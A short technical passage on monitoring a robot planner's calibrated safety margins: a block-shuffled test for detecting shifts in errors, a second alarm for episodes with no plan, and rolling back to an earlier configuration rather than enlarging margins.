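Liang and colleagues compare new errors with calibration errors to decide when to start adapting, and the same comparison can serve as an alarm. To allow for dependence between successive errors, they shuffle the data in blocks and check how often chance alone produces as large a difference. This test can detect a change before misses accumulate, but it also reacts to changes that do not affect coverage.

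A second alarm should count episodes where the planner found no plan. A robot that brakes whenever the corridor is busy may have very few misses, so it would look well calibrated by the miss count alone.

When the miss alarm goes off, it is better to return the robot to an earlier configuration whose calibration is still valid, or take it out of service, until new episodes show what has changed. Simply installing a larger margin would change the policy again, and in the corridor, going from 1.0 to 1.5 metres would leave the robot unable to pass anyone.
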